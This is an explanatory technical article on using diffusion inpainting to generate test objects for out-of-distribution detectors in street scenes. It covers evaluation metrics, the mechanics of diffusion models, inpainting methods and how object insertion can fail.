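# Diffusion inpainting as a source of test objects for out-of-distribution detectors, and how the edits fail

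## What an out-of-distribution detector is and how it is tested

A semantic segmentation model gives every pixel of a photograph a class, such as road, car or person. It can choose only among the classes in its training labels, so it may label a wild animal crossing the street "road" because no class fits. *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation* (de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues, 2024) starts from this danger. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows an actual example, in which a strong segmentation model labels a tiger "person" with high confidence. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is a method for catching such errors. It scores an image, an object or a pixel by how unlike the training classes it is, and a high score can trigger braking or pass the decision to a human.

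Testing an OOD detector requires photographs of unusual objects in the setting where the model will work, and few such photographs exist. On roads, for example, unusual objects are rare, and staging them in traffic costs money and can be dangerous. Diffusion inpainting can create substitutes by using a generative model to paint an unusual object into a masked part of a real photograph, leaving the rest unchanged.

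### Objects inside and outside the training classes

An object is in-distribution (ID) if it belongs to one of the classes the model learned to recognise, and otherwise it is out-of-distribution (OOD), or an outlier. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026) uses n for the number of known classes and labels everything else n+1.

Whether an object is OOD therefore depends on the model as well as the object. A sheep is OOD for a model trained on Cityscapes, a collection of European street scenes with 19 evaluation classes, but ID for one trained on Pascal VOC, whose 20 everyday classes include sheep. An unusual appearance alone does not make an object OOD. In *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) exclude a car in a novel colour from their definition of an anomaly because it is still a car. They also acknowledge that some class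 boundaries are unclear, such as those between cars, vans and rickshaws, and they mark doubtful regions "void" and exclude them from scoring.

A common baseline score is the highest probability the model assigns to any of its known classes, with a low value treated as a sign of novelty. In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) found that when a model has hundreds of classes, it spreads probability over several similar classes, so an object from a known class can also score low. They instead use the largest logit, which is the model's raw output before conversion to a probability.

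### Whole images, boxes and pixels

A whole image usually counts as OOD only if it contains no object of any training class, even in the background. This rule is of little use for street scenes, where an outlier such as a stray sheep appears among cars and traffic signs, so work on street scenes needs to locate the outlier within the image.

Anomaly segmentation gives every pixel an out-of-distribution (OOD) score, so an unfamiliar object always gets scored, even if the scores are wrong. Object detectors draw boxes around objects and name them. They are trained to treat unlabelled objects as background, and most OOD methods for them score only the boxes the detector has drawn. If the detector draws no box around an unfamiliar object, such as a sheep, that object gets no score.

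Detectors often miss unknown objects. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) ran a standard detector, trained on the driving dataset BDD100K, on the OOD images of the field's usual benchmark. In one part of the benchmark, the detector produced no box above the confidence threshold for 59% of the images, so published scores for that part are based on about 40% of its images. When they checked predictions against the labelled objects, they found that detectors correctly identified about 14% of unknown objects that resembled the training classes and between 3% and 9% of the least similar ones.

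Ilyas and colleagues, who use inpainted outliers for training rather than testing, found the same gap on real obstacles. An earlier method, which adds artificial outliers only to the detector's internal features, located 16 of the 557 objects in the RoadObstacle set and produced 17 false boxes. Their own detector, trained to box painted outliers as an extra class, located 474 but produced 471 false boxes. In a test set of painted objects, an object that the detector ignores can therefore be left out of the score, so that the miss has no effect on it.

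### Turning scores into a grade

Suppose a detector gives the following invented anomaly scores to the 20 ID objects and 20 OOD objects in a test. A higher score means a more unusual object.

| Anomaly score | ID objects | OOD objects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 16 |
| 0.30 | 7 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.10 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 1 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD object scores higher than a random ID object. The table's 20 OOD and 20 ID objects form 400 pairs. Each of the sixteen OOD objects at 0.80 outranks 19 ID objects (304 pairs), each of the three at 0.20 outranks 12 (36 pairs), and the last outranks none. The OOD object therefore scores higher in 340 of 400 pairs, an AUROC of 0.85. Guessing would give 0.5. Some papers use scores that are higher for normal objects and count how often the ID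 object scores higher, which gives the same AUROC.

FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is more treacherous, because two different quantities go by that name.

- Convention (a) treats ID as the positive class. The threshold sits where 95% of ID objects pass as normal, and FPR95 is the share of OOD objects that pass with them. In the table, a threshold of 0.5 passes 19 of the 20 ID objects and 4 of the 20 outliers, so FPR95 is 20%.
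- Convention (b) treats OOD as the positive class. The threshold sits where the detector flags 95% of the outliers, and FPR95 is the share of ID objects that it flags too. A threshold of 0.15 catches 19 of the 20 outliers and flags 8 of the 20 ID objects, so FPR95 is 40%.

The detector and its scores are identical under both conventions. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) gives the formulas for (a). The road benchmarks that score pixels use (b), which is relevant to safety because it measures how many false alarms come with catching nearly everything. In *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023) traced unstated switches between the two conventions in papers that cite one another. Knowing which class is positive is not enough to identify the convention. In *OpenMIBOOD* (2025),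 a medical benchmark, OOD is the positive class but the threshold still depends on 95% of the ID data. Before comparing results, a reader has to check whether the 95% refers to ID or OOD data.

Neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on how rare outliers are. Multiplying the ID column by 100 changes neither number, but at the threshold of 0.15 the detector now raises 819 flags, of which 19 are right. Precision, the share of flags that are right, drops from 70% to about 2%. The area under the precision-recall curve (AuPRC) reflects this drop because it summarises precision over all levels of recall, the share of outliers that the detector flags. A common way to compute it is average precision (AP), the sum of the precision values at each step up in recall, each weighted by the size of the step. In the example, AP falls from 0.88 to 0.11.

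In one widely used validation set of street scenes, Chan and colleagues count 0.23% of pixels as anomalous and 81% as ordinary. On a simulated street benchmark, the best detector that Hendrycks and colleagues tried had an AUROC of 89.3% and an AuPRC of 10.6%. Because AUROC can be high when AuPRC is this low, the road benchmarks rank methods by AP or AuPRC. But AP shifts with the share of outlier pixels, so a test set with large painted objects will tend to give higher values than one with small objects, even if the detector separates outlier pixels from ordinary ones equally well in both.

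AP is defined differently for boxes. In *OoDIS*, Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues (2024) count a predicted box as correct only if its overlap with the labelled box, divided by the total area the two cover, passes a threshold. They compute AP at ten thresholds from 50% to 95% and average the results. Missed objects lower this AP because they reduce recall. The score also depends a good deal on how closely the boxes fit. One detector from Ilyas and colleagues reaches 87.5% on RoadObstacle at the 50% threshold but 57.6% on the average.

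### Where test objects used to come from

The easiest way to make test images is to cut objects out of some photographs and paste them into others. For Fishyscapes Static, Blum and colleagues took objects with no Cityscapes class from Pascal VOC (cats, sofas, boats, aeroplanes) and pasted them into Cityscapes photographs at random sizes and positions, placing mammals more often in the lower half. They matched the general look of the camera but could not recreate shadows and lighting, which would require 3D models. Hendrycks and colleagues object that a detector can do well by using edges, orientation and lighting to recognise that an object was pasted in. The set also leaves little room for improvement, as *OoDDINO* (2025) reaches an AP of 95.26% on it.

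Staged datasets avoid pasting objects into images by filming real objects on real roads. For *Lost and Found*, Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016) filmed 37 kinds of obstacle in 13 street settings and annotated 2,104 frames. Variety is limited, since only nine of the test objects are absent from the training set. The original labels also treat children and bicycles as hazards, though both fall under Cityscapes classes. Blum and colleagues removed those sequences and relabelled a subset for their own benchmark. The camera matches the one used for Cityscapes, but many of the scenes are car parks, industrial areas and small residential streets.

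Test images from the web show stranger objects. Lis, Nakka and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis*, collected 60 photographs of animals, rocks, lost tyres and other unusual objects on or near roads, and outlined the objects by hand. Chan and colleagues extended this RoadAnomaly set to 100 images with 26 types of object. The objects and scenes are real, but the cameras, viewpoints and landscapes differ from those of the training data. One detector in their comparison, which measures how far a pixel's features lie from those of the training classes, has an FPR95 of 8.7% on the relabelled Lost and Found validation images and 87.0% on the web images. The objects also differ between the two sets, so the increase cannot be attributed entirely to the change of scene.

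De Jorge and colleagues examined the anomaly scores behind such results. Outlier pixels scored very high in every dataset they tried, but ordinary pixels scored as more anomalous where the scenes differed from the training data. This makes a detector look worse than it would on familiar streets. Cars can also encounter unfamiliar streets, and they grant that detection under such a shift may be worth studying, but they argue that in practice vehicles will work in areas that their training data represent well.

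Simulation gives full control but takes a lot of work. To build StreetHazards, Hendrycks and colleagues spent several months adapting a driving simulator, then inserted 250 different 3D models with correct lighting. They concede that sizes and locations may be unnatural, and the objects include whales, submarines and pirate ships. The training images are also simulated, so a score on StreetHazards is little direct evidence of how a model trained on photographs would perform. The same team also tried withholding classes from a real dataset. They removed images with motorcycles, trains and bicycles from its training part and used those three classes as the outliers, which keeps the scenes real but tests only three kinds of object.

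### What inpainting has to deliver

De Jorge and colleagues use these shortcomings to derive four requirements for a test set. Its scenes should differ little from the training scenes, its images should look realistic, it should let testers add new objects on demand, and it should require few resources to set up. Their own qualitative ratings follow.

| Test set | Little shift | Realistic outliers | New objects on demand | Low set-up cost |
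|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Static (pasted) | good | poor | medium | medium |
| Lost and Found, Fishyscapes version (staged) | medium | good | poor | poor |
| RoadAnomaly, SegmentMeIfYouCan (web and staged) | poor | good | poor | poor |
| StreetHazards (simulated) | poor | medium | medium | poor |
| POC (inpainted) | good | medium | good | good |

The last row is Placing Objects in Context, and the grades come from its own developers, who have an interest in the comparison but rate their pipeline only "medium" for realism. The grades follow from how inpainting works. It alters one patch of a suitable photograph, so the camera, street and weather stay the same. A text prompt names the object, so adding a new outlier takes only a few words. The generative model also tends to adapt the object's lighting to the scene, which cut and paste does not.

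All of this holds only if the edited region contains an OOD object and little else in the picture changes. Ilyas and colleagues show a street scene in which the model was prompted to replace a car with an outlier but generated another car. If nobody notices, the test includes an ID object labelled OOD, and a detector that correctly treats it as ID is marked wrong.

Even a small amount of such label contamination can greatly distort FPR95. Suppose a detector scores every true outlier above every ID object, but 10% of the supposed outliers are ID objects with typical ID scores. Under convention (a), its FPR95 is 9.5% instead of zero, because a threshold that passes 95% of ID objects also passes 95% of the mislabelled ones. Under convention (b), its FPR95 is 50%, because flagging 95% of the supposed outliers requires flagging half of the mislabelled ones, and therefore half of all ID objects.

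Test sets of real photographs have had this problem on a larger scale. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the usual OOD test sets for ImageNet, a large image-classification dataset. They found ID objects in 59.5% of the images from one set and 57.0% of those from another. In the second set, more than 85% of a strong detector's "false positives" contained an ID object. This lowered the scores of better models most, because they were more likely to recognise the ID objects.

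The inserted object should differ from the detector's training data only in its class. If the painted patch differs from the surrounding photograph in texture or noise, a detector can flag the patch for that reason and still be credited with detecting an unfamiliar object, such as a sheep. Blum and colleagues included real photographs alongside those with pasted objects, partly to expose methods that detect the edit. De Jorge and colleagues also paint ordinary cars and people into their test scenes, so a detector that only separates painted from photographed pixels will raise false alarms on them.

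## How a diffusion model fills a masked region

A diffusion model makes images with a neural network trained to estimate the noise added to photographs. It starts from random noise and repeatedly removes a little of the estimated noise until a picture remains. Inpainting uses the same procedure but confines the new content to a masked region. Whether the result can serve as a test object depends largely on how much information about the old object enters the calculation, and on what keeps the rest of the photograph unchanged.

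### Adding noise and taking it away

Let $x_0$ be a clean image, written as a list of numbers, and let $e$ be a list of random numbers of the same length, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The noisy image at step $t$ is

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,e$$

The number $a_t$ is close to 1 at the first step and close to 0 at the last, so the photograph fades as the noise grows. A fixed schedule sets the small variance $b_t$ of the noise added at each step $t$, and $a_t$ is the product $(1-b_1)(1-b_2)\cdots(1-b_t)$. This formula lets a program jump straight to any noise level without passing through the earlier ones. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) used 1,000 steps, with $b_t$ rising evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02.

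Training repeats one small exercise. The program picks a photograph, a step and some noise at random, mixes them by the formula, and gives the network $x_t$ and $t$. The network returns an estimate $\hat e$ of the noise, and training adjusts it to reduce the squared difference between $\hat e$ and $e$. An estimate of the noise is also an estimate of the clean image, since the formula rearranges to

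$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\hat e}{\sqrt{a_t}}$$

At high noise levels a great many photographs could lie behind the same $x_t$, so $\hat x_0$ is close to a blurry average of them. This is why sampling proceeds gradually. Each step removes part of the estimated noise and adds back a little fresh noise $z$, scaled by a constant $s_t$:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-b_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{b_t}{\sqrt{1-a_t}}\,\hat e\right) + s_t z$$

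The last step adds no fresh noise. Early steps settle the layout and the large shapes, and later ones fill in texture. Different random numbers lead to different pictures, so the same mask and prompt can produce a good sheep on one run and a bad one on the next. Newer samplers save time by using only some of the noise levels, often 25 or 50 out of 1,000.

### Working on a compressed image

Running a large network dozens of times on every pixel of a photograph takes a lot of computation. To reduce it, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, first train an autoencoder. Its encoder network compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers, called latents, and its decoder network turns the grid back into an image. The diffusion model then adds and removes noise only in the latents, and the decoder runs once at the end. The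 formulas above still hold, with $x_0$ now standing for the latents of the photograph.

Stable Diffusion, the openly available model family that grew out of this work, compresses an image into a grid with one-eighth the height and width and stores four numbers per cell. A photograph of 512 × 512 pixels, with three colour values each, goes from 786,432 numbers to 16,384 on a 64 × 64 grid. Inpainting code has to shrink the mask to the same grid, where each cell stands for 8 × 8 pixels. A distant obstacle on the road that is 16 pixels wide in the photograph is only two cells wide on the grid, so the mask cannot follow its outline closely. The compression also loses detail across the whole picture, which can leave a generator trace.

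### How the prompt steers the result

A separate network, the text encoder, turns each word or word fragment in the prompt into a list of numbers. The denoising network uses these lists through cross-attention. At each position in the grid, it computes a query and compares it with a key for every fragment. It then converts the matches into weights that add up to 1 and mixes in the fragments' content in those proportions. A region where "sheep" gets a high weight receives more of what the network has learned about sheep.

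This alone often follows the prompt too loosely, so most programs add classifier-free guidance. They run the network twice at every step, with the prompt and without it, and exaggerate the difference:

$$\hat e = \hat e_{\text{without}} + w\,(\hat e_{\text{with}} - \hat e_{\text{without}})$$

With $w = 1$, the result is the ordinary prompted estimate. With $w = 7.5$, a common setting, if the estimate for one latent value is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, guidance pushes it to 0.95. The network can make both estimates because its developers left out the captions for part of the training, 10% of the time in later versions of Stable Diffusion. Some programs replace the empty prompt with a negative prompt that names unwanted content, and the same formula then steers the result away from that content.

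Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed*, point out that strong guidance (a large $w$) inflates the magnitude of the output and can overexpose the image. They rescale the guided output to counter this. When inpainting outliers, a low $w$ makes it more likely that the object in the prompt never appears, but a high $w$ can give the patch more contrast than the surrounding photograph.

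### Putting the known pixels back at every step

An ordinary diffusion model can fill a masked region without being trained for inpainting. The program denoises the whole picture but repeatedly overwrites everything outside the mask with the original. *RePaint* (Lugmayr, Danelljan and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known version of this method. Let $m$ be 1 inside the region to repaint and 0 elsewhere (the reverse of the paper's convention). One step goes as follows.

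1. The network denoises the current picture from level $t$ to level $t-1$, which gives $x_{t-1}^{\text{new}}$.
2. The program takes the original photograph and adds fresh noise to bring it to level $t-1$, which gives $x_{t-1}^{\text{known}}$.
3. It joins the two along the mask:

$$x_{t-1} = m \odot x_{t-1}^{\text{new}} + (1-m) \odot x_{t-1}^{\text{known}}$$

The sign $\odot$ means multiplication position by position. The original has to carry noise because the network requires the same noise level everywhere. Lugmayr and colleagues write this level as $t$, but the original and generated parts match only at $t-1$. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) use $t-1$ in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting*, as does *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (2026), which fills in dead regions of a particle detector. Liu and colleagues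 use inpainting as an OOD detector. They train their model only on in-distribution images and classify a picture as OOD if the model repaints part of it very differently from the original.

The method is weakest where the filled region meets the original, because each step draws the known part from the original image without using what the network has just generated next to it. Lugmayr and colleagues show a picture of a dog in which the plain method fills a hole with matching fur where fur makes no sense. At the next step the network adjusts both parts toward a better fit, but the program then overwrites the known part again, and the later steps make changes too small to repair a large mistake.

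As a remedy, their program joins the two parts, adds noise to return the whole picture from level $t-1$ to level $t$, then denoises it again. Some of what the network painted survives the extra noise, so each repetition can bring the painted part closer to matching the known part. The benefit levels off after about ten repetitions. Their final version uses 250 noise levels, ten repetitions and jumps of ten levels at a time, which makes it much slower than a single pass. Rout, Parulekar and colleagues (2023), in *A Theoretical Justification for Image Inpainting using Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, analysed a simplified linear setting and found a remaining bias that misaligns the known and generated parts and hampers recovery of the true image, even when the process has only two states. They propose a correction that provably recovers the image in that setting, though a linear model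 is much simpler than a real street scene.

RePaint takes no text, so it can continue a road surface but cannot paint a sheep on request. An earlier method, Blended Diffusion, also starts from a model without text input but steers it with CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a caption. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue in *SmartBrush* that CLIP mostly captures the picture as a whole, so it does little to make the object fit the mask. The simplest option uses a text-to-image model, such as ordinary Stable Diffusion, and restores the known latents at each step. According to Xie and colleagues, this tends to produce partial objects and inconsistent surroundings because the network never receives a clean view of the scene. In the early steps, when the layout forms, the street around the hole is almost entirely noise.

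### Training a model to inpaint

The alternative is to give the network the clean surroundings as an extra input and train it to use them. Stable Diffusion's inpainting version works this way. An ordinary Stable Diffusion network receives four channels, meaning four numbers per grid cell, which hold the noisy latents. As sd-legacy's *Stable Diffusion Inpainting model card* explains, the inpainting network receives nine:

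| Channels | Content |
|---|---|
| 4 | the noisy latents, which change at every step |
| 4 | the latents of the photograph with the masked region removed |
| 1 | the mask, shrunk to the latent grid |

The developers started from an ordinary model and set the weights of the five new input channels to zero, so the extra inputs had no effect at first. The network learned to use them during 440,000 further training steps. The training masks were synthetic, and a quarter of them covered the entire image, which turns the task into ordinary text-to-image generation and preserves the model's ability to do it.

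At every step this network has a noise-free description of the kerb, the lane markings and the light around the masked region, so it can match them from the start. Hugging Face's user guide *Inpainting* compares the two kinds of model on the same mask. The ordinary model leaves the outline of the mask visible, while the inpainting model blends the patch in more naturally. The guide reports little difference between them for simple jobs, such as erasing rocks from a road.

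Xie and colleagues criticise the use of random masks in training. A random mask over a street photograph often covers only asphalt or half a car, while the caption describes the whole scene. The network can then lower its error by continuing the surroundings and making little use of the text, which is one cause of prompt neglect. Their own model trains on masks that each follow the outline of a single object and are paired with a description of it. They also blur some of the masks, in the extreme case to a plain box, and give the network each mask's precision as an input. A user can then ask for an object that fills the mask exactly or for one that lies somewhere inside it. In the second case the network also predicts the object's outline, so the program can keep the original background around it.

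A diffusion model given a mask can still change the area outside it. Hugging Face warns that inpainting models are more likely to do this than ordinary ones, because their training rewards a smooth transition. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) stress in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* that the decoder redraws every pixel from the latents, even if the latents outside the mask stay exactly the same. To guarantee an unchanged background, the program has to paste the original pixels back over the finished image, which makes the seam more visible.

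### Denoising strength

Instead of starting the masked region from pure noise, many programs can start from the original photograph with some noise added. A setting called denoising strength controls what share of the noising process the program applies before repainting. At a strength of 0.7 with 50 sampling steps, the program adds noise up to about 70% of the way, skips the first 15 denoising steps and runs the remaining 35. A low strength preserves the original colours and shapes, which is useful for retouching a picture but usually unwelcome when replacing a car with a sheep.

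The schedule determines how much of the car is left. For Stable Diffusion, Lin and colleagues give it as

$$b_t = \left(\sqrt{0.00085}\,(1-i) + \sqrt{0.012}\;i\right)^2, \qquad i = \frac{t-1}{999}$$

so the noise added per step grows from 0.00085 at step 1 to 0.012 at step 1,000. To find what survives at step 700, multiply the first 700 values of $1-b_t$. The product, $a_{700}$, is 0.0831. Its square root, 0.288, is the coefficient of the original, and the coefficient of the noise is $\sqrt{1-0.0831} = 0.958$. Over all 1,000 steps the product is 0.00466 and its square root 0.068. The same calculation gives the other rows here.

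| Starting step | Coefficient of the original | Coefficient of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.527 | 0.850 |
| 700 | 0.288 | 0.958 |
| 900 | 0.120 | 0.993 |
| 1,000 | 0.068 | 0.998 |

The exact starting point also depends on which levels the sampler visits. One common spacing for 50 steps uses levels 981, 961 and so on down to 1. Skipping the first 15 puts the start at level 681, where the original has a coefficient of 0.31 instead of 0.29.

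With a coefficient of 0.29 against noise of 0.96, fine detail is almost completely lost. Large features survive much better, because the noise in each grid cell is independent and averages out. Suppose a car covers 100 cells, roughly 80 × 80 pixels, and its average value in one latent channel is 1. At step 700 that average contributes 0.29, while the noise, averaged over 100 cells, has a typical size of only 0.96/10, or about 0.1. The car's overall colour therefore stands out clearly from the noise. So, to a lesser degree, do large parts of it, such as a dark windscreen above a pale bonnet.

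In an example from Replicate, a company that hosts image models, the prompt asks for an orange cat in place of a white dog. The cat comes out whitish at a strength of 0.8 and properly orange at 1.

Lin and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion had learned during training to infer the average of each latent channel, and with it the brightness of the picture, from even the 0.068 left at the last step. As with the car, averaging reduces the noise. Over all 4,096 cells of the grid, it shrinks to about 0.016, well below 0.068.

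### When the program starts from pure noise

"Maximum strength" can therefore mean either adding the maximum amount of noise to the original, which leaves 7% of it in the mixture, or discarding the original and starting from random numbers alone. Lightrun's *Inpainting example is using data from the masked parts with strength 1* reproduces a user's complaint about an early version of Hugging Face's inpainting code. At a strength of 1, the original content of the masked area should have had no influence, but when the area had been white, the model very often filled it with white. Starting from the fully noised original would explain this.

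Diffusers, the Hugging Face library that many projects build on, later added a strength setting to its main Stable Diffusion inpainting program, as described in the change note *Adding 'strength' parameter to StableDiffusionInpaintingPipeline*. At a strength of exactly 1, the default, the masked region starts from pure random noise, and at any lower value it starts from the original plus noise. Since the five extra channels contain only the mask and the photograph with the masked region removed, at a strength of 1 the old object can affect the new one only through what lies outside the mask, such as a shadow it cast.

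The strength must be exactly 1 to keep the original image out of the starting point. The code file *tryon pipeline*, which adapts the inpainting program for virtual clothes fitting with a larger model, Stable Diffusion XL, has a default strength of 0.9999. With 50 sampling steps, the program multiplies 50 by 0.9999 and rounds down to 49, so it skips one step and starts from a mixture that includes the original. On the schedule and spacing above, it starts at level 961, where the original has a coefficient of about 0.09. Anyone who uses the default therefore gives the model a faint copy of the old object. If a study reports "full strength" without naming the program and the exact value, readers can't tell which of the two starting points it used.

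Starting from pure noise also has a drawback. In training, even the noisiest images kept a trace of the original's brightness, and the network learned to use it. Pure noise averages to zero, which corresponds to medium brightness. Lin and colleagues show that whole images from Stable Diffusion up to version 2.1 therefore come out neither very dark nor very bright, even for a prompt such as "solid black background". An inpainting model also receives the clean surroundings, which should help it choose a suitable brightness, but they did not test inpainting. If the bias carries over, it would matter most for objects painted into night scenes.

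### Editing by instruction, without a mask

Another family of models edits a photograph from a written instruction, such as "replace the car with a sheep", and needs no mask. InstructPix2Pix, which Tim Brooks, Aleksander Holynski and Alexei Efros introduced in 2022, established the approach. They used a language model to write edit instructions and Stable Diffusion to generate matching before and after pictures, then trained a network to produce the after picture from the before picture and the instruction. The network receives the noisy latents and the latents of the complete original photograph. Separate guidance weights control how closely the result follows the instruction and how closely it follows the photograph.

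The editing models of 2025 and 2026, such as the FLUX Kontext and Qwen-Image-Edit families, are far larger than earlier ones and can follow much more complicated instructions. They still take a photograph and an instruction and produce a complete new picture.

This is useful for making test objects because the model can use the original car to set the sheep's size and position, and can also redraw the shadow, which a tight mask would leave in the shape of a car. But the calculation does not copy the rest of the street. The other cars, the signs and the road look the same only because the model has learned to reproduce what the instruction does not mention, and it may still shift a kerb or redraw a distant pedestrian. The original photograph's pixel-level labels may then no longer fit the edited one.

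With mask-based inpainting, the tester knows in advance which pixels may contain the outlier and can restore all the others from the original. After an edit by instruction, someone has to locate the new object and any other changes. Comparing the two pictures pixel by pixel is not enough, because the model redraws every pixel and small differences appear everywhere. A tester can still draw a mask afterwards and keep only the edited pixels inside it, but this removes any part of the new shadow that falls outside the mask.

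## Choosing the place, the object and the crop

Before a diffusion model can paint an outlier into a street photograph, someone has to choose the object, its position and how much of the photograph to give the model. A bad choice can leave a sheep hovering above the pavement, or give the model so few grid cells that it can paint only a smudge.

### From an empty road to a labelled outlier

The POC pipeline of de Jorge and colleagues needs little more than a photograph and a list of object names, for example a Cityscapes photograph and the name "sheep".

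1. The program sends the photograph and the location prompt "the road" to Grounded SAM. This tool combines Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector that draws boxes around whatever a text names, with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which traces the outline of an object at a given spot. Together they mark the pixels that belong to the road.
2. Within that area, the program picks a region at random. The user sets limits on its size and position.
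3. It cuts out a square around the region and gives it to Stable Diffusion's inpainting model with the prompt "A good photo of" plus the object's name.
4. It runs Grounded SAM again with the name "sheep" to find the new object's outline, which becomes the label. This search covers only the painted region, because searching the full photograph often produced false positives. If the tool finds no sheep, the program rejects the image.
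5. It blends the sheep back into the original photograph.

The last step uses the formula

$$x_{\text{final}} = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot \tilde{x}$$

where $x$ is the original photograph, $\tilde{x}$ is the painted version and $m$ is the outline of the sheep after a Gaussian blur. Well inside the sheep $m$ is 1, and it falls smoothly to 0 outside. If a pixel near the edge has $m = 0.25$, an original brightness of 100 and a painted brightness of 60, its final value is 90.

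The blend follows the sheep's outline rather than the whole region the model repainted, so if the model altered a lane marking beside the sheep, the marking returns to its original state. The blur also preserves some of the shadows and reflections the model painted, but only near the outline. A long evening shadow would fade out a short way from the sheep's feet.

De Jorge and colleagues tested two of their design choices with human participants. In the first study, participants saw pairs of images, one where the pipeline guided the object onto the road and one where the object was placed at random, and chose the more realistic. They preferred guided placement in 43% of cases and random placement in 18%, with no clear preference in the other 39%, so guided placement received about 70% of the clear preferences. Road covers much of a Cityscapes photograph, so a random position is often sensible.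 Moving the region also changes the object that the model paints, even with the same random seed, so participants were partly comparing different objects. The paper does not report how many people took part or how many pairs they saw, so the precision of these percentages is unknown.

The second study tested an extra image-to-image pass, in which a generative model reworks the finished picture with an empty prompt to hide the join. The pass made no significant difference in 71% of cases and added artefacts that clearly reduced realism in 25%. Participants preferred its result in the other 4%. The damage was easiest to see in lettering. The words "Hotel Austria" on a road sign were legible before the pass but not after it. The final pipeline uses only the Gaussian blend.

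They also tried editing by instruction with InstructPix2Pix. When they asked it to add an object, it tended to replace something already there, often the Mercedes star on the bonnet of the recording car. After they cropped out the bonnet, it replaced the edge of the pavement instead.

The finished pipeline produced test sets from Cityscapes, IDD (Indian road scenes) and ACDC (real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow). All three sets use the same list of objects, which makes it easier to separate the difficulty of the scene from the difficulty of the outlier.

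### Open road or an existing object

POC paints into free space, which requires a plausible size as well as a plausible position. On a flat road, perspective fixes the size. If the camera is $c$ metres above the ground and the base of an object lies $d$ pixels below the horizon, an object $S$ metres tall appears

$$h = \frac{S\,d}{c}$$

pixels tall. Seen from a camera at 1.5 metres, a sheep 0.75 metres tall should span half the distance from its feet to the horizon: 100 pixels if its feet are 200 pixels below the horizon, but only 20 pixels if they are 40 below.

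POC chooses the region's size at random instead of applying this rule, and relies on the inpainting model to paint an object of a suitable size inside the region. This works to some extent, since the model paints a bird much smaller than a rubbish bin in the same region. But de Jorge and colleagues also saw that the model tended to fill the whole region, and when it does, the random choice determines the animal's size.

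The alternative is to replace an object already in the photograph. The new object then stands where a real one stood, at roughly the right scale for that distance. *Reference-Guided Diffusion Inpainting For Multimodal Counterfactual Generation* (2025) reuses existing positions to avoid results such as a car on the pavement. However, it inserts ordinary cars and pedestrians, and it guides the model with a picture of the desired object.

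When one object is replaced with another, the region to be filled is the size of the old object, which may not suit the new one. A gerbil in place of a car will be either enormous or much smaller than the region. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) replaced objects with animals and household items, and found that the new objects were usually smaller than the old bounding boxes, so the boxes no longer fitted as labels.

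More seriously, the model may retain part of the old object. Ilyas and colleagues, who paint outliers to train detectors, found that on free road the model may paint nothing, which leaves an empty patch labelled as an outlier. They also found that where a car stood, the model may paint another car. This failure is harder to notice because the new car fills the region just as an outlier would.

Replacing existing objects puts outliers where cars, lorries and cyclists already are, and seldom in the middle of an empty lane. Free-space painting can produce small, isolated objects on the road, like those in the real RoadObstacle set. Replacement also removes ID objects. In the NuImages driving photographs that Ilyas and colleagues edited for training, the number of labelled cars fell from 46,745 to 38,100. In a test set, this would leave fewer ordinary cars on which a detector could raise false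 alarms.

Position can affect a detector's result even if the object stays the same. Mütze and colleagues painted objects at 2,000 random road positions in each of several scenes and found that the positions where open-vocabulary detectors missed them formed clusters, even when every object was a robot. All their boxes measured 100 × 130 pixels at every distance. By the perspective rule, an object 100 pixels tall with its base 50 pixels below the horizon would be twice as tall as the camera's height above the road. Part of the apparent effect of position may therefore come from objects that were far too large for their distance.

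In some training data, only the object's place is unusual. In *LARAD*, Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) copied familiar roadside objects from Cityscapes photographs, pasted them onto the road, and removed floating or distorted results by hand. They reasoned that a detector trained on exotic objects may learn to react to unfamiliar textures and miss, say, a rubbish bin in the driving lane. A familiar object in the wrong place is a real hazard, but a different one from an object of an unfamiliar class. If a test set contains sheep in impossible places, we can't tell from a high score whether the detector reacted to the sheep or to their position.

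### Naming the object

For POC's test sets, de Jorge and colleagues wrote a fixed list of 25 outliers that they considered plausible on a street. It includes a pushchair, a wheelie bin, a cement mixer, dumped mattresses and clothes, and animals from cats to crocodiles. A short list is easy to inspect, but its words still have to be chosen carefully. "Trolley", for example, can mean a tram in American English, and Cityscapes counts trams as trains, which are ID. The list also has separate entries for crocodiles and alligators, which few viewers could tell apart at the size of a road obstacle. The test sets also include objects painted from six ID names (rider, bicycle, motorcycle, bus, person and car), which a detector should not flag.

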